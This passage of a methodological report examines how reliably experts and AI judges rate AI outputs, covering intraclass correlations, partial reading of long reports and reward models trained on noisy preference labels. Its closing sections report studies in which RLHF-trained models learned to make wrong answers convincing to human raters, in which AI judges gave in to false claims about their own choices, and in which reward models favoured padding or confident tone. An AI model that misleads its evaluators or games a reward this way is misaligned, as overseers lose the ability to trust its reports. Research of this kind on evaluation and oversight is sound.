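The simulated clients probably caused much of this last result. Experts described them as compliant, with little resistance or ambivalence, so the counsellors had few arguments to soften and the experts had to score a skill they had hardly seen. Simulating more resistant clients might solve this problem, but adding more experts would not.

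Kiuchi and colleagues report reliabilities of 0.79 to 0.84 on the other four scales for scores averaged over all 15 experts, but no session was rated by that many. For an average over nine experts, the typical number per session, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.69 to 0.76.

The ratings were still good enough to compare two of the AI counsellors. Both ran on GPT-4 Turbo, one with a one-line instruction and the other with a detailed procedure for reflecting the client's words and asking questions. Each expert who rated one also rated the other with the same type of client, so differences in strictness between experts cancelled out. The counsellor with the detailed procedure scored 0.80 points higher overall, with a confidence interval of 0.44 to 1.16.

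Four AI judges scored the same sessions three times each. Two of them, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, preferred the counsellor with the one-line instruction by about half a point. Their overall scores agreed much more from run to run (ICCs of 0.72 and 0.81) than the experts agreed with each other (0.25). A developer who chose a judge for its consistency could therefore get the opposite ranking to the experts'. The AI judges often rewarded a respectful tone and quick planning, while the experts complained of shallow reflection and too much direction.

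The study covers only 18 sessions, all from 2024 models, so it can't show how current AI counsellors would compare. The experts did not train together on the scales, and some co-authored the study.

### How an ICC can be negative

In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, two experts rated 21 AI-written plans for finding biomarkers that predict how lung-cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Nine plans came from models working alone and 12 from models with access to a package of research instructions and tools. For overall quality, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was −0.15 for a single expert's rating and −0.36 for the average of both experts' ratings.

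The formula for the estimate shows how this happens. With two raters who are equally strict, the ICC for one rater is

(B − E) / (B + E)

where B is the mean square between plans and E is the residual mean square. Suppose the experts give four plans the scores 5 and 6, 6 and 5, 5 and 6, and 6 and 5. Every plan averages 5.5, so B is zero and the ICC is −1. The experts have disagreed by only one point each time, but their averages show no difference between the plans.

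If the plans are equal in quality, B and E estimate the same quantity, and the ICC will be negative about half the time. With 21 plans, an estimate of −0.15 is compatible with a true reliability of up to about 0.29, so it doesn't show that these experts agreed less well than the diabetes clinicians did. Averaging the two ratings can't have made them less reliable. The formula for averages gives −0.36 because the single-rater estimate is negative.

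In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, plans produced with access to the package scored 0.39 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the two experts' scores for the same plan differed by an average of 0.67 points. The paper therefore treats the effect as smaller than the noise and calls the result exploratory.

The caution is right, but the comparison mixes two levels. The 0.67 describes disagreement about one plan, whereas the 0.39 is a difference between averages of many plans. If the experts' errors are random, 0.67 points of disagreement corresponds to an error of about 0.42 points in each plan's average score. Over nine and 12 plans, this contributes a standard error of only

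0.42 × √(1/9 + 1/12) = 0.19

The total standard error, which also includes real differences between plans, was about 0.26 points. An effect of 0.39 points is 1.5 times that, too small to rule out chance. With four times as many plans, the standard error would fall to about 0.13, and the same effect would be clear even without better agreement among the experts.

Rating more plans would not remove any preference the raters share for the neat structure that the package encourages. All the plans addressed the same research task, and AIPOCH, the company that ran the study, makes the package.

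### A conclusion that survives unreliable ratings

An audiology study produced a clear result even though its raters agreed only moderately. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared a system built on GPT-5 with 17 practising audiologists. Both conducted text consultations with the same simulated patients, in 58 cases. Four raters, some of whom had also supplied consultations, scored the transcripts without being told their source. Two raters scored each transcript, and none scored their own work.

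The 116 consultations received 232 ratings. The ICC was 0.57 for one rater and 0.73 for the average of two. On a five-point scale, the AI scored 1.35 points higher on average and scored higher in all 58 cases. All four raters favoured the AI, by 0.64 to 2.34 points. When the same rater scored both consultations for a case, the AI scored higher in 107 of 115 comparisons.

The ICC of 0.57 is higher than in the other studies, but most of it again comes from the gap between the AI's and the audiologists' scores. That gap of 1.35 points accounts for about 0.46 of the 0.75 total variance in the two-rater averages. The averages have an ICC of 0.73, so about 0.55 of that 0.75 is reliable, which leaves only 0.09 for differences between consultations within each group. One rater's reliability within either group would therefore be roughly 0.2, about the same as for the counselling experts. This estimate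 is rough because different pairs of raters scored different transcripts.

The raters may therefore have been poor at telling AI consultations apart, but their comparison of the AI with the audiologists is convincing. Each comparison used the same case, which removes differences in difficulty, and averaging over 58 cases removes most of the random error. The gap between the AI and the audiologists is about 14 standard errors, compared with 1.5 in the biomarker study.

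The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The published confidence interval of 1.15 to 1.54 points accounts for variation between cases but not between raters. Treating the four raters as a sample of audiologists widens the interval to at least roughly 0.2 to 2.5 points. The rater who gave the AI its largest lead scored only Chinese consultations, which may be why the lead appeared twice as large in Chinese as in English. Leaving out that rater roughly halves the difference between the languages.

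Agreement among the raters also can't show that the rubric measures good care. Li and colleagues used the same 21-item rubric to develop the AI's instructions and to judge its consultations, but the human audiologists never saw it. The AI's largest leads were on written plans and shared decision-making, which explicitly earn points on the rubric. The difference on the yes-or-no item for avoiding invented facts was only 0.03 and could easily be due to chance.

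Some of the AI's 19 instructions would also need correction before clinical use. One has it list anxiety and depression as diagnoses when a screening score is high, which is outside an audiologist's usual role. Another discourages urgent referral once a specialist has seen a sudden symptom, even if the symptom gets worse. Raters who used a different rubric, or none, could test whether the AI's advantage extends beyond the behaviours it was built to show.

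## Long texts: how much must be read

The clinicians in the previous cases rated short answers and single sessions. Raters of a 40-page report may not finish it, and may not all read the same parts. Published studies often leave it unclear how much raters read. Mei and colleagues found that only about half of the papers they reviewed include the guidelines for raters, so readers of the other half can't check whether raters were required to read the whole text.

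### The part read as a facet

Suppose a report has N sections, and a rater reads n of them, chosen at random, and scores the report by their average quality. If quality varies between the sections with variance σ²(s), the error variance of her score is

σ²(s)/n × (1 − n/N) + σ²(rater)

The left-hand term is the sampling error from the sections she skipped. Its finite-population correction, 1 − n/N, falls to zero once she has read everything. The right-hand term is rater error, which comes from her taste and lapses.

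With 20 sections, a variance between sections of 0.80 and five sections read, the sampling error is

0.80/5 × (1 − 5/20) = 0.12

Without the correction, the formula would give an error of 0.04 even for a rater who had read all 20 sections.

In the worked example for generalizability theory, rater error was 0.60 and real differences between reports had a variance of 0.30. The table combines those values with the sampling error.

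| Who reads what | Pages read in total | Sampling error | Rater error | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, a quarter | 10 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| One rater, everything | 40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Four raters, the same quarter | 40 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| Four raters, a different quarter each | 40 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

One rater's score is barely more reliable when she reads the whole report instead of a quarter of it. Dividing the same 40 pages among four raters doubles the coefficient, provided the same four people rate every report. The example assumes that rater error stays at 0.60 however much a rater reads. In practice, reading more would partly average out a rater's lapses on particular pages, but not the effect of her taste.

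The formula also assumes that each rater reads a random selection of sections. Left to themselves, people tend to start at the beginning and lose attention as they go, as the workers in the mouse-tracking experiment did. If a report gets worse towards the end, such readers will all overrate it, and adding more of them won't correct the error.

### Clause by clause or all at once

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) was an early experiment on judging long texts in small pieces. The texts were 120 summaries, averaging a little over 200 words, of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. Raters judged faithfulness, meaning that a summary states nothing its source doesn't support. Three raters gave each summary an overall score, and three judged each clause as faithful or not. The clause-by-clause score was the share of clauses judged faithful.

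| Summaries | Spread between raters, overall score | Spread between raters, clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with copying from the source limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The spread is the standard deviation between raters of the same summary, on a 100-point scale. Averaging many small judgments should reduce it somewhat, because independent slips cancel out. If a summary has 20 clauses and a rater has a 10% chance of misjudging each, the slips move the score by only about 6.7 points. The large drop for the stories may also be partly due to the raters, since the overall scores came from an earlier project. For the biomedical summaries, Krishna and colleagues collected both kinds of score themselves, and the improvement was smaller.

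Clause-by-clause scoring probably did improve reliability, because it also gave narrower confidence intervals for correlations with automatic metrics, about 0.15 wide instead of 0.35 on the biomedical summaries. A smaller spread alone wouldn't show this, since clause-by-clause scores might also differ less between summaries. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

Krishna and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if raters had judged only a random half of the clauses. Kendall's tau between these scores and the full ones was 0.78 to 0.89. Because the half is part of the whole, the expected tau would be 0.50 even if every judgment were pure noise. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the observed values imply that scores from two separate halves would correlate at about 0.77 to 0.94, which is still high.

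When raters judged only half the clauses, the spread between their scores increased by 30% to 40%. Scores were more accurate when each rater judged a different random half than when all raters judged the same half, as the sampling formula predicts.

*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the advantage extends beyond faithfulness. Six physicians rated 300 answers to patients' questions, a third of them written by doctors and the rest by GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians rated each answer, sometimes as a whole and sometimes by rating up to six randomly chosen sentences one at a time.

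| Quality | Agreement on whole answers | Agreement on single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Warning of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

The two values for single sentences come from different ways of combining the ratings. The statistic is Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters who are guessing would choose every category equally often. The physicians found almost nothing wrong, so their high agreement on correctness is as hard to interpret as the Remote Labor Index's 94%. Two people who each marked a random 97% of answers as correct would have a kappa of 0.88.

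The low agreement on relevance is easier to explain, because a sentence of background can look irrelevant alone but useful in context. The doctors' own answers, which were the shortest, scored 0.78 for correctness when physicians rated whole answers and 0.99 when they rated individual sentences. Bologna and colleagues suspect that physicians rating whole answers mark short ones down for their length. The physicians may also have noticed omissions, which aren't visible in a single sentence.

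Scores from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores from six, and Bologna and colleagues recommend the shorter version to save money. This is weaker support than the half-samples in *LongEval* provide. Because the three sentences are among the six, pure noise would produce a rank correlation of about 0.69. At a correlation of 0.8, two separate sets of three sentences would correlate at only about 0.3.

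### How long to watch before scoring

Mashburn, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Observation Length and Presentation Order*, varied how much of a recorded lesson raters saw before giving a score. They used three 40-minute lessons from each of 47 teachers. Eight trained raters, two in each condition, watched the full lessons, but in pieces of different lengths. In one condition, raters watched the halves of all the lessons in shuffled order, so they might see the second half of a lesson days before the first.

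| What raters watched before each score | Emotional support | Instructional support | Classroom organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole 40 minutes | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 20 minutes, shuffled | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 20 minutes, in order | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| 10 minutes, in order | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

The values are generalizability coefficients for teachers. Mashburn and colleagues conclude that 20 minutes may be enough and 10 too few. But each condition had only two raters, so a weak pair could have produced the same pattern, and none of the differences between coefficients was statistically significant. Fritz (2016), in *Increasing Observation and Feedback Efficiency to Improve Instructional Quality*, found that scores from 10 minutes of a 30-minute reading lesson correlated strongly with whole-lesson scores, though with only eight groups of pupils. Ho and Kane's 15-minute observations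 were about 60% as reliable as observations of a full lesson.

The effect of order is clearer. Raters' emotional support scores for the two halves of a lesson correlated at 0.76 when they scored one half right after the other, and at 0.47 when the halves were shuffled. The raters' first impressions seem to have influenced their second scores, as in Ho and Kane's study, so the second score added little information when the halves were scored consecutively. Both raters in that condition also became harsher over the weeks on two of the three scales. Shuffling spreads such drift across all the teachers.

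This carry-over becomes rater error that scoring more segments of the same lessons can't remove. For emotional support in the 20-minute ordered condition, the published variance components imply that cutting the same lessons into an unlimited number of segments would bring the coefficient to only about 0.73. Doubling the number of raters would bring it to about 0.77, and doubling the number of lessons to about 0.81. Someone who rates a report chapter by chapter probably carries impressions forward too. Shuffling chapters from different reports would prevent this but make each chapter harder to understand.

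### One fatal error in 40 pages

Averages are a poor guide when a single mistake can make a report worthless. Suppose one page of a 40-page report contains a miscalculation that invalidates the conclusion. A rater who reads a random quarter of the report misses that page 75% of the time. Three raters who read the same quarter also miss it 75% of the time, and when they do, they will agree that the report is good if the other pages are good. If they read three non-overlapping quarters, the chance that they all miss the page falls to 25%, and one person who reads everything is certain to see it.

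People can read a page without noticing an error on it. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had doctoral students check AI-written research reports claim by claim. The students had published in the field, written the research questions themselves and picked the reports they felt most confident about. Among the claims, the researchers hid 143 with known answers, including 120 in which they had inserted an error, such as a reversed cause and effect. The students' full pay depended on how they judged these 143 claims.

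They judged 60.8% of the 143 claims correctly. This means they caught between 53% and 73% of the inserted errors, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they got right. An ordinary reader would probably catch fewer, because nobody asks her to judge every sentence. The table shows the probability that nobody finds the fatal error, both for readers who always notice it when they reach it and for readers who each independently notice it 60% of the time.

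| Who reads what | Pages read in total | Missed by perfect readers | Missed by readers who notice 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, a quarter | 10 | 75% | 85% |
| Three raters, the same quarter | 30 | 75% | 77% |
| Three raters, a quarter each, chosen independently | 30 | 42% | 61% |
| Three raters, three different quarters | 30 | 25% | 55% |
| One rater, everything | 40 | 0% | 40% |
| Three raters, everything | 120 | 0% | 6% |

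Even a specialist who reads the whole text may therefore miss a fatal error. If the error is particularly subtle, all three readers may miss it, and the 6% figure is too optimistic.

How the raters' verdicts are combined matters as much as what they read. If three raters each read a different quarter of a report, at most one of them can see the error, so a majority vote would always accept the report. Averaging their scores would make that rater's objection harder to notice. A developer who divides a report among raters needs a rule that when any rater raises a serious objection, the page it concerns is checked again.

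### Reading time and reading aids

Checking every claim in a long text properly is rarely practical. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 hours to check 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim over several rounds. A report can contain hundreds of claims. In a pilot, their annotators concentrated well on the first few claims and then got worse.

But more time doesn't always produce better judgments. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators judged legal work whose quality the researchers had deliberately varied. Filling in a rubric took a median of 4.73 minutes and comparing two outputs took 1.92 minutes, yet the comparisons recovered the intended quality differences better. Annotators still preferred the better version in only 66.9% of comparisons. De Langis and colleagues found that pairs of raters who disagreed had read slightly more slowly than pairs who agreed (338 versus 315 milliseconds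 per word). Difficult choices probably cause both slow reading and disagreement. To measure how an extra hour of reading affects judgments, researchers would have to assign reading times at random.

Pointing raters to the relevant passages saves time mainly on the first few judgments. Krishna and colleagues highlighted sentences in the source document that might support each clause of a summary. Raters detected planted errors with 92% accuracy with the highlights and 93% without them. Automatic highlights reduced the median time for the first five clauses from 116 to 85 seconds per clause, but did not reduce the median over all clauses, because raters soon knew the document. Most raters said they had to read the whole document anyway, so judging half the clauses takes more than half the time.

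AI can help more by choosing what people read. Huang and colleagues selected about 40 claims per report, favouring those central to its argument and those an AI checker flagged as doubtful. Suppose a checker flags a fifth of the claims, and these include 80% of the serious errors. A random fifth would include only about 20%. But the error rate among the selected claims then overstates the rate for the whole report, unless the analyst corrects for each claim's chance of being selected.

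*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar division of labour at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from AI answers. Online workers judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, and an AI fact-checker judged 87.7% correctly. People then took over only the 280 sentences (15%) on which the AI's confidence was lowest. When raters could see the AI's search results and quoted evidence, and their majority vote decided these sentences, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

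The method can't correct mistakes that the AI makes confidently. Based on the published accuracies, the AI misjudged about 236 sentences. Only about 111 of these were among the 280 that people saw, so people could not correct the other 53%.

Raters' accuracy also depends on what the AI shows them. On the 280 difficult sentences, evidence without a verdict raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI added its reasoning and verdict, raters did better where it was right and worse than unassisted raters where it was wrong, so they gained little overall. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

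The students who checked research reports resisted bad advice better. After judging the claims alone, they reviewed the verdicts and reasoning of an AI agent that was right on 73% of the hidden claims. Students switched to the agent's verdict 80% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, but only 17% of the time when it was wrong and they had been right. Accuracy rose to about 80%, and after two more rounds with stronger agents it reached 90.9%. Students reviewed only the claims on which they and the agent disagreed, so an error they shared went unnoticed until a better agent caught it.

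### Contradictions between sections

Some errors are not on any one page. If page 6 gives a market's size as $4 billion and page 31 as $9 billion, each page looks fine, and only someone who has read both can object. A rater who reads a random 10 of 40 pages sees both with a probability of

(10/40) × (9/39) = 0.058

Even reading half the report gives only a 24% chance. To reach 90%, a rater has to read 38 of the 40 pages.

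Dividing the report among raters worked well for measuring average quality, but it fails for finding two pages that conflict. If four people each read a different random quarter of the 40 pages, every page gets read, but the same person reads both conflicting pages only 23% of the time. To guarantee that someone reads both while each person reads only two quarters, six people would have to read a total of 120 pages. One person could read the whole report instead, which is only 40 pages of reading, but she would have to remember what page 6 said when she reached the conflicting statement on page 31.

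Software doesn't have this difficulty with memory, but a report with 200 claims contains 19,900 pairs of claims to compare, so a tool has to search for likely conflicts. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) tested a tool that highlights claims in a Wikipedia article that may conflict with other claims in Wikipedia. Eight experienced editors spent 30 minutes on one article with the tool and 30 minutes on another without it. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with the tool, even though they could use search engines and chatbots only when they didn't have it. With eight editors, the size of the gain is uncertain, and the number they found doesn't show how many they missed.

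### Which questions a partial reading can answer

A reader can estimate features that occur throughout a report, such as its average quality, style or density of errors, from a random part of it. If 20 of 200 claims are wrong, a perfect checker who reads 50 at random will on average estimate the error rate at 10%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. In a comparison of two systems, the sampling error shrinks further with every additional report, so a developer usually learns more from reading a quarter of each of 40 reports than from reading ten in full.

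Checking the same 50 claims can't show that a report is free of errors, because even if the checker finds nothing wrong, the other 150 could still contain about ten errors. Partial reading is therefore not enough to decide whether a client can rely on a particular report, unless mistakes would do little harm. It also can't establish whether the conclusion follows from the evidence or whether the chapters contradict each other.

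Raters must also read the whole text to identify omissions. A rater who reads a quarter of a medical report and finds no warning about side effects doesn't know whether the warning is missing or on a page she hasn't read. The physicians in *CQA-Eval* agreed poorly about risk warnings even when they rated whole answers, so reading everything may not be enough. With a list of the warnings an answer should contain, they would at least know what to look for.

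## Preference labels and the reward models trained on them

Developers use human judgments to train AI systems as well as to evaluate them. Training needs far more scores than people can supply, so developers usually fit a reward model to the human labels, which predicts from an output's text how much people would like it. They then train the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The labels are less reliable when raters read only part of an output, apply different standards or make mistakes, and the damage depends on whether the raters' errors are random or shared.

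### From comparisons to scores

Most labels are comparisons, in which a rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns these choices into scores. Each output has a reward r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two reports have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring report a 73% probability, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P for each choice, where P is the probability the model assigns to that choice. This loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred report one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower.

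Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what the formula assumes about raters. Each output has one fixed value, each rater adds a personal bias to it, and the rater picks the output with the higher total. The difference between a rater's biases toward the two outputs follows the same bell-shaped (logistic) distribution for every pair. In generalizability theory, this bias is the rater-by-output interaction, and the model assumes it is equally large for all outputs. That is doubtful for long outputs, since a report on a contested question probably divides readers more than a routine spreadsheet does.

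Labels are also sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 each on average. In a typical training set, each response appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate its reward separately. The reward model therefore has to generalise from the features that preferred texts tend to have. Random errors in the labels of similar reports can then cancel out. But every text has a length and a tone, so the reward model can also easily learn any preferences about them that raters share.

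### What random errors do

Suppose that each label is the wrong way round with probability e, regardless of the pair. If raters would choose A with probability p without such errors, the labels favour A with probability

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

A reward model fitted to these labels underestimates the differences between outputs. The table uses e = 0.176, the label error rate derived from agreement on GDPval, and a higher rate of 0.30.

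| True difference in reward | Preference without errors | Fitted difference, e = 0.176 | Fitted difference, e = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.08 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.47 | 0.81 |

Random labeling errors shrink the differences between learned rewards, large differences most of all, but the better output in each pair still wins more than half of the comparisons between the two. Sun and colleagues argue that only this order matters, because developers use rewards to pick better outputs and would pick the same ones under any rescaling that preserves the order. With enough labels, random errors should therefore do little harm.

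The shrunken differences no longer add up. A true difference of 2 shrinks to 1.08, and two of those make 2.16, but a true difference of 4 shrinks to 1.47. If the comparisons are spread evenly over the outputs, the best-fitting scores still have the right order. If they are uneven, the order can be wrong. Suppose outputs A, B, C and D have true rewards of 4.2, 4, 3 and 0, and raters compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. At e = 0.176, A's fitted score is 1.48 above D's. B's is 0.62 above C's, and C's is 1.34 above D's, so B's is 1.96 above D's and therefore higher than A's. More labels of the same three pairs would not correct the order, but a training method that allows for e would.

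Random label errors also limit a reward model's measured accuracy, as they do for the automated judge on GDPval. With a label error rate of e, even a perfect reward model matches single labels only 1 − e of the time, or 70% at e = 0.30. At e = 0.176, a reward model that matches 78% of labels is right on about 93% of pairs.

### The price in extra labels

Random errors shrink the better output's lead over an even split from p − ½ to (1 − 2e)(p − ½). The sampling error of the observed share stays at about 1/(2√n) for n labels on close pairs. To keep the same ratio of lead to sampling error, a developer needs

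1 / (1 − 2e)²

times as many labels. This is 2.4 times as many at e = 0.176 and 6.25 times at e = 0.30. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The factor is higher for clear pairs. Estimating a true difference of 2 as precisely as before takes 4.3 times as many labels at e = 0.176, though which output is better is soon obvious.

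A developer can calculate the factor from agreement alone. When two raters agree on a share A of pairs, a label's reliability, (1 − 2e)², equals 2A − 1, so the developer needs 1/(2A − 1) times as many labels as it would if they were perfect. At GDPval's 71% agreement, reliability is 0.42 and the developer needs 2.4 times as many. The result is the same when error rates vary between pairs. For example, if everyone agrees on 42% of pairs and splits evenly on the rest, only 42 of every 100 labels carry information, so the developer again needs 2.4 times as many.

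### Preferences that raters share

Collecting more labels does not average out a bias that all raters share, because that bias is part of the universe score. Suppose each page of padding lowers a report's true quality by 0.2 points, but raters' preference for length adds 0.5 points to the reward. The reward model then learns to add 0.3 points for each page of padding. Ten pages of padding would lower the report's quality by 2 points but raise its reward by 3, enough for raters to prefer the padded report 95% of the time.

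The reward model might miss the 0.3-point gain with few labels, but would estimate it almost exactly with a million. Random errors at e = 0.176 would shrink the estimated gain to about 0.2 without changing its sign.

Such a bias can be hard to notice before training. If quality and length vary independently among ordinary reports and raters give length half as much weight as quality, the reward still has a 0.89 correlation with quality. But during training, the AI system can raise its reward by adding pages, which is easier than adding correct analysis. Length may be a fair sign of thoroughness in the reports people rated, but stop being one once a system adds length to raise its reward.

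The same applies to a confident tone. If raters trust assertive reports and don't have time to check the claims, the system gets more reward for removing its caveats than for verifying its sources.

### When people don't notice that their choice has changed

Treating labeling errors as random assumes that the rater has a real preference and sometimes records the wrong one. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold such preferences by adapting a psychology experiment on "choice blindness". In the original experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and most didn't notice when the experimenter handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it.

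Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of short AI responses. After four of these comparisons, they saw the response they had rejected on the next page, labeled as their choice, and were asked to justify it. They objected in 18 of the 200 cases (9%), and all 18 objections came from 11 people.

| What the justification contained | Share of swapped cases |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen response | 9% |
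| Reasons that fitted the response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the swapped response | 21% |
| General praise that would fit either | 35.5% |

The 91% is not a label error rate, because ordinary labelling records the choice the rater made before any swap. A third of the justifications also fitted the original choice, so those raters probably remembered their reasons and either overlooked the swap or didn't bother to object. The 21% who praised the content of a response they had just rejected are stronger evidence of weak preferences. The responses were at most 500 characters long, and nobody has run the experiment with reports that take an hour to read. After an hour's work, raters might remember their choice better, or they might remember only that one report seemed more thorough.

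AI judges were not a safe substitute for human ones. Wu told 15 language models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected this, but some of them relied on being able to see their earlier written reasoning. When that reasoning was removed, the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but argued for the other response, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

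### Reward models trained on corrupted labels

Wu then measured what wrong labels do to a reward model. The training data were 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences that Anthropic released in 2022. Wu reversed a random share of the labels and tested the resulting models on 8,552 untouched comparisons. For the smaller of two architectures, DeBERTa, the results were:

| Labels reversed | Loss of accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the uncorrupted model |
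|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The average margin by which the preferred response's reward exceeds the other's fell much faster than accuracy. Wu estimates that the margin had halved by the time 16.3% of labels were wrong for DeBERTa, and 32.6% for the larger Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy hardly reflects this drop because it depends only on which response has the higher reward. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice that a tenth of the labels were wrong.

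It is less clear how much this matters. Under the formula for random errors, the margin should halve at an error rate of 25% or lower. DeBERTa's result fits this but Gemma's doesn't, so the formula only roughly describes real training. A smaller margin is also harmless in itself, since doubling every reward would restore it. The changed rankings are better evidence of damage, although two models trained on identical labels from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs.

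Unreliable test labels also make the loss of accuracy look smaller. If the test labels have the 63% agreement that Anthropic reported for this dataset, the measured loss is about half the real one, so a measured loss of 4.5 points would mean a real loss of about 9.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a model trained on the original labels. When half the labels were reversed, the picks were no better than random ones, because such labels contain no information. But the scores the corrupted model gave its picks kept rising as the number of responses increased. The highest of 64 random numbers will usually exceed the highest of four, so a rising reward is no evidence of rising quality.

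Reversing the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins changed the ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the 30% with the largest margins. Real raters make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so reversing a random 30% of labels may understate the harm. However, Wu reversed every label among the close pairs, which is a consistent error, while people would get many of them right.

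The model trained on pure noise tended to score longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and reward. Wu describes this model as ordering responses by length, which is too strong because the correlation leaves most of the order unexplained. Randomly reversed labels contain no preference for length, so the correlation must have come from the model or its training. Longer responses also tended to score higher with the original labels, with a correlation of 0.16.

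### How noisy preference datasets are

Estimates of the noise in a dataset depend heavily on how researchers obtain them. HH-RLHF alone has three:

- When Anthropic released the data in 2022, its researchers agreed with the paid annotators about 63% of the time. By the formula used for GDPval, this implies a label error rate of about 25%. Wu takes the same figure to mean 10–15%.
- The 50 workers in Wu's experiment agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 33%. They saw only short responses, which may have been harder to tell apart.
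- Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, report 39%. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a trained classifier confidently contradicts, and nobody judged the responses again.

Among the other datasets, Cleanlab flagged the smallest share of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF (1.4%) and the largest in SHP (47.8%), which consists of votes on the discussion site Reddit. It flagged 3.6% of the human labels in HelpSteer and 6.1% of the AI labels in UltraFeedback.

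These percentages measure how well a classifier can predict the labels, not how often raters err. A classifier that shares the raters' bias towards long answers will flag few of the labels that result from it. For HH-RLHF, Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of comparisons, so they seem to have split each pair into one good and one bad response. A decent response that lost to an excellent one would then be labelled "bad", and the classifier could flag that label although the rater made no mistake. This may explain some of the difference between 39% for HH-RLHF and 3.6% for HelpSteer, whose raters scored responses individually.

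When several people have labelled the same pairs, their agreement is a better guide, but ties and close calls lower it, as mistakes do. For research reports, the best figure comes from Lv and colleagues, who found 71.4% agreement when experts had to pick a winner. This implies a need for about 2.3 to 2.4 times as many labels, the same as for GDPval.

### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes AI answers better or only more convincing. The test used programming problems and questions about long stories, all with known answers. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten to judge a program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

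After training, the AI was generally better at making wrong answers look right. People approved its answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the experiment, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. People also made more mistakes when judging them. For example, their error rate on programs rose from 31% to 46%.

The programming experiment shows that a reward can match raters' approval more closely than correctness does. Raters mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two raters (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49, so the easy tests were the better reward by the usual standard of agreement with people.

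*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the experiments with stories. They found that the training code had cut the stories so short that, in about 87% of cases, the AI system couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model was not given the story. The AI system could therefore earn a higher reward only by sounding more plausible.

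Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with the full stories, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore depends on more than the cuts to the stories. They didn't repeat the human judgments or the other two experiments. They doubt that the similar but milder cuts in the programming data explain most of the effect there.

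An online version of the critique includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who stand by their interpretation. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That reason fits someone who judges a research report without opening its references, but it doesn't justify hiding the story from the AI system, which in practice would have read its sources.

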